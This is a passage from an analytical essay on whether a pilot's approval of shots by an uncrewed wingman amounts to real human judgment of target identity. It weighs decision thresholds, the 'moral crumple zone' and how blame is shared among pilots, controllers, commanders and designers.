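| Knowledge of how the label can be wrong | Good for familiar equipment | Depends on training and on warnings from the wingman | Poor without provenance |
| Real possibility of refusing | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the pilot has few grounds for it |

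When the fighter's own sensors are on the target, the pilot can judge its identity before approving the shot, although four targets at once may leave too little time. When only the wingman's sensors are on it, the pilot's ability to judge depends mostly on what the designers let the pilot see. If the wingman sends a picture of the target before sending its label, and reports its own faults, the pilot may know as much as if the fighter had made the detection. If it sends only a symbol and a request for permission, the pilot can do little more than endorse the wingman's track.

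A pilot with only a network track usually endorses someone else's identification. The IFF query is a partial exception, because a valid friendly reply lets the pilot judge that the aircraft is a friend and gives a strong reason to refuse the shot. A missing reply adds little evidence, since the track's label may already be based partly on an earlier one, so the pilot still cannot judge that the aircraft is an enemy.

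### Firing on another person's word

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that pilots fired on other people's identifications long before uncrewed wingmen existed. A pilot calls DECLARE, the controller answers HOSTILE, and the pilot shoots. The F-15E pilot over Utah fired at a target that an Army radar had found. If these shots don't count as human judgments under the four conditions, the conditions might seem to require something air forces have never provided.

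However, the conditions apply to whoever identifies the contact, who may not be the pilot. A controller who compared a signature with the track's origin and checked the friendly flight schedule has judged the contact's identity, and the pilot can reasonably rely on that judgment. The pilot's approval is still an endorsement, but it is based on a human judgment. The Wedgetail operator at Woomera could rely on the Super Hornet's crew in this way.

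Automatic labelling can remove the controller's judgment too. If a classifier on one aircraft labels a track hostile and the network sends the label to a controller, a wingman and a pilot, all of them may accept it without examining the aircraft, each assuming that someone else has checked. The task force commander who agreed to the Vincennes shot was in a similar position. A pilot therefore needs to know whether any person has examined the evidence, and a data link could send that information with the label's origin.

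### Judgment in advance

People also exercise judgment before the flight. Commanders choose the identification criteria, lawyers review them, and engineers set thresholds. They can spend days on this and are not under fire. Under the protocol, which refers to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, planners share the work of judgment. A carefully written rule may also be fairer than a tired pilot, because it applies equally to the first contact and the twentieth.

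This is a good argument for putting effort into the rules, but a rule deals with kinds of aircraft and evidence. The Patriot system's criteria for identifying a missile, for example, also fitted a Tornado descending to land. Someone who considers the particular case can notice a fact that the rule leaves out, such as a radio report that a damaged friendly aircraft is coming home along that route.

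Criteria can also go out of date. If commanders wrote them for the first night of a war, when few airliners were flying, they could be dangerous a week later, after airlines had resumed flights. A person approving the shot could catch this, but only if they knew the assumptions behind the criteria.

### When the software knows better

The defenders' best argument is that the fused track may be more accurate than the pilot's own check. The track may combine data from several radars, an infrared sensor and IFF, while the pilot has only a few seconds to glance at a screen. A pilot who relies on a poor check may do more harm than good.

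Suppose the software labels 100 tracks hostile, but one of them is friendly. The pilot checks each track and refuses half of the shots at friendly aircraft and 10 per cent of the shots at enemies. On average, this saves half a friendly aircraft but lets about ten enemies go. If one in ten of those enemies then shoots down a friendly aircraft, the check leads to the loss of about one aircraft, which is more than it saves. If five of the 100 tracks are friendly, the same check saves 2.5 aircraft and leads to the loss of about one, so it is well worth having.

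Whether pilots should question the software's label for an aircraft depends on how often the label is wrong, and no air force has published that error rate for its uncrewed wingmen. A very low rate would be a good reason to rely on the software, but doing so would leave the decision about which aircraft are enemies to the software and the people who built and tested it. An air force could defend that choice, but it should not describe the pilot's approval as a check on identity.

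Adding the pilot's approval could make the system less reliable than a single safeguard designed to work alone. Engineers might accept a looser threshold for "hostile" because they expect the pilot to check the label, while the pilot might approve the shot because engineers have tested the labeling.

### A signature and the blame

Critics argue that approval is only a formality when the person giving it cannot contest the label. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times also reported her view that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a system's recommendation. Those three requirements are close to three of the four conditions, and her description fits a pilot who has only a network track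 and several targets.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the operator of an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone" after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had little control over what it did. She studied the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were using.

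The military cases support Elish only in part. The captain of Gettysburg lost his command after faulty equipment helped mislead him, but the Navy also paid to repair the equipment. All three senior reviewers supported the captain of Vincennes because he had relied on what his crew told him. Reviewers might also support a pilot who trusted a wingman's label.

If the pilot acted reasonably on the label, the controller reasonably passed it on and the engineers met their specification, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the death of a friendly crew. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument against autonomous weapons, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the weapons did. When a wingman has to ask for approval, there is always a human to name, but naming the pilot answers Sparrow's objection only if the pilot could have known better.

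In 2018, the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control of a machine. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its situation, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system's capabilities and their own moral responsibility for it. That person does not have to be the one who presses the button. An approval that was only an endorsement could therefore meet these conditions if a commander or designer understood how the labels worked and where they failed, but not if everyone assumed that someone else understood this.

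The critics can also underestimate the value of an approval that involves no check of the target's identity. The wingman must still stop before each shot. Suppose a faulty software update labels every friendly aircraft hostile. A wingman with standing permission could fire all its missiles within a minute. A pilot who had to approve each shot might approve the first, then hear a friendly crew call for help on the radio and refuse the rest. This protection is limited, since the calls to stop in the Gettysburg case went unheard or were ignored. But without a separate approval for each shot, the pilot would have no chance to refuse the later ones.

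### Deciding to fire without judging identity

Identity is only one part of a decision to fire. Even if a track is certainly an enemy, the pilot may refuse the shot because an airliner is behind it and the missile's seeker could pick up the airliner instead, or because the enemy is turning for home. The pilot may also want to save the missile for a more dangerous target, or avoid revealing the wingman's position. These decisions require skill and knowledge of the wider situation, and a pilot with only a network track may still make them well.

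The U.S. Air Force could truthfully say that the decision to release a weapon remains with a human even if software alone had identified the target. The directive's phrase "human judgment over the use of force" is broad enough to cover this arrangement. But a careful decision about when to fire does not protect a friendly aircraft mislabeled as hostile, because waiting for a better shot only makes the missile more likely to hit it.

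A pilot also cannot fully judge what risk to take without knowing how reliable the identification is. Suppose that the pilot regards a shot at a friend or an airliner as k times as bad as letting an enemy go. Leaving other considerations aside, the pilot should fire only if

p > k / (k + 1),

where p is the probability that the target is hostile. If k is 20, the threshold is about 95 per cent. The pilot should hold fire at a contact with a 91 per cent chance of being hostile and approve a shot at one with a 99.9 per cent chance. In the earlier fusion example, both would have the same symbol. By showing only the word "hostile", the display has already decided part of the risk question for the pilot.

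The right threshold also changes with the situation. A commander defending a city against cruise missiles might set k at 2 and accept a 67 per cent probability, while a patrol near a busy air route might need a k of 1,000. A pilot who could see an accurate probability could adjust the threshold to the situation. If the designers fix one threshold in software, they make that choice for every mission.

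### How responsibility is shared

It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. Suppose a network counts one signature reading twice and so labels a friendly aircraft "hostile". The pilot has time for an IFF query, which the aircraft's working transponder would answer, but skips it and approves the shot.

The pilot is responsible for skipping a quick check that would have saved the friendly aircraft. The controller is also responsible if they vouched for the label without checking its source when it was available. The commander let a network label justify a shot and could have required a query first. The designers let the software treat a copy as new evidence. They could also have made the wingman send its own query and refuse to launch after a friendly reply.

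If the friendly aircraft is instead a new type missing from the shared signature library, and its transponder has failed, no check in the cockpit would reveal the mistake. Most of the responsibility then falls on the people who maintained the library and the commander who knew, or should have known, that it was out of date. Punishing the pilot for approving the shot would make the pilot what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

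Existing rules cover the military side of this chain better than the industrial side. The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care. Its ethical principles make Pentagon personnel responsible for developing and using AI, but they do not mention contractors' engineers. The White House memorandum holds commanders accountable for certain obligations on matters such as free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, but it does not address who is accountable when an aircraft is misidentified.

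American courts have given victims little recourse against designers. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. A state can therefore compensate victims without holding any individual responsible, but compensation does not show which designer or commander should have acted differently.

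Military oversight of designers also has gaps. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But designers would have to specify a warning for a failed interrogator, or a way to see the evidence behind a label, in those requirements.

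If the United States sold uncrewed wingmen to an ally on terms similar to those for Patriot missiles, American trainers would share responsibility for what the ally's pilots knew about the labels. A retired American service member told New Lines Magazine that US personnel oversee training and maintenance when an ally buys Patriots (*A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, 2026).

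Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct what each person saw. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the September hearing that policymakers should consider whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that complex AI can make a recommendation hard to reconstruct. Besides a recording of the missile launch and the pilot's approval, investigators would need the label's sources and confidence, any failed queries, and the display as it looked when the pilot approved.
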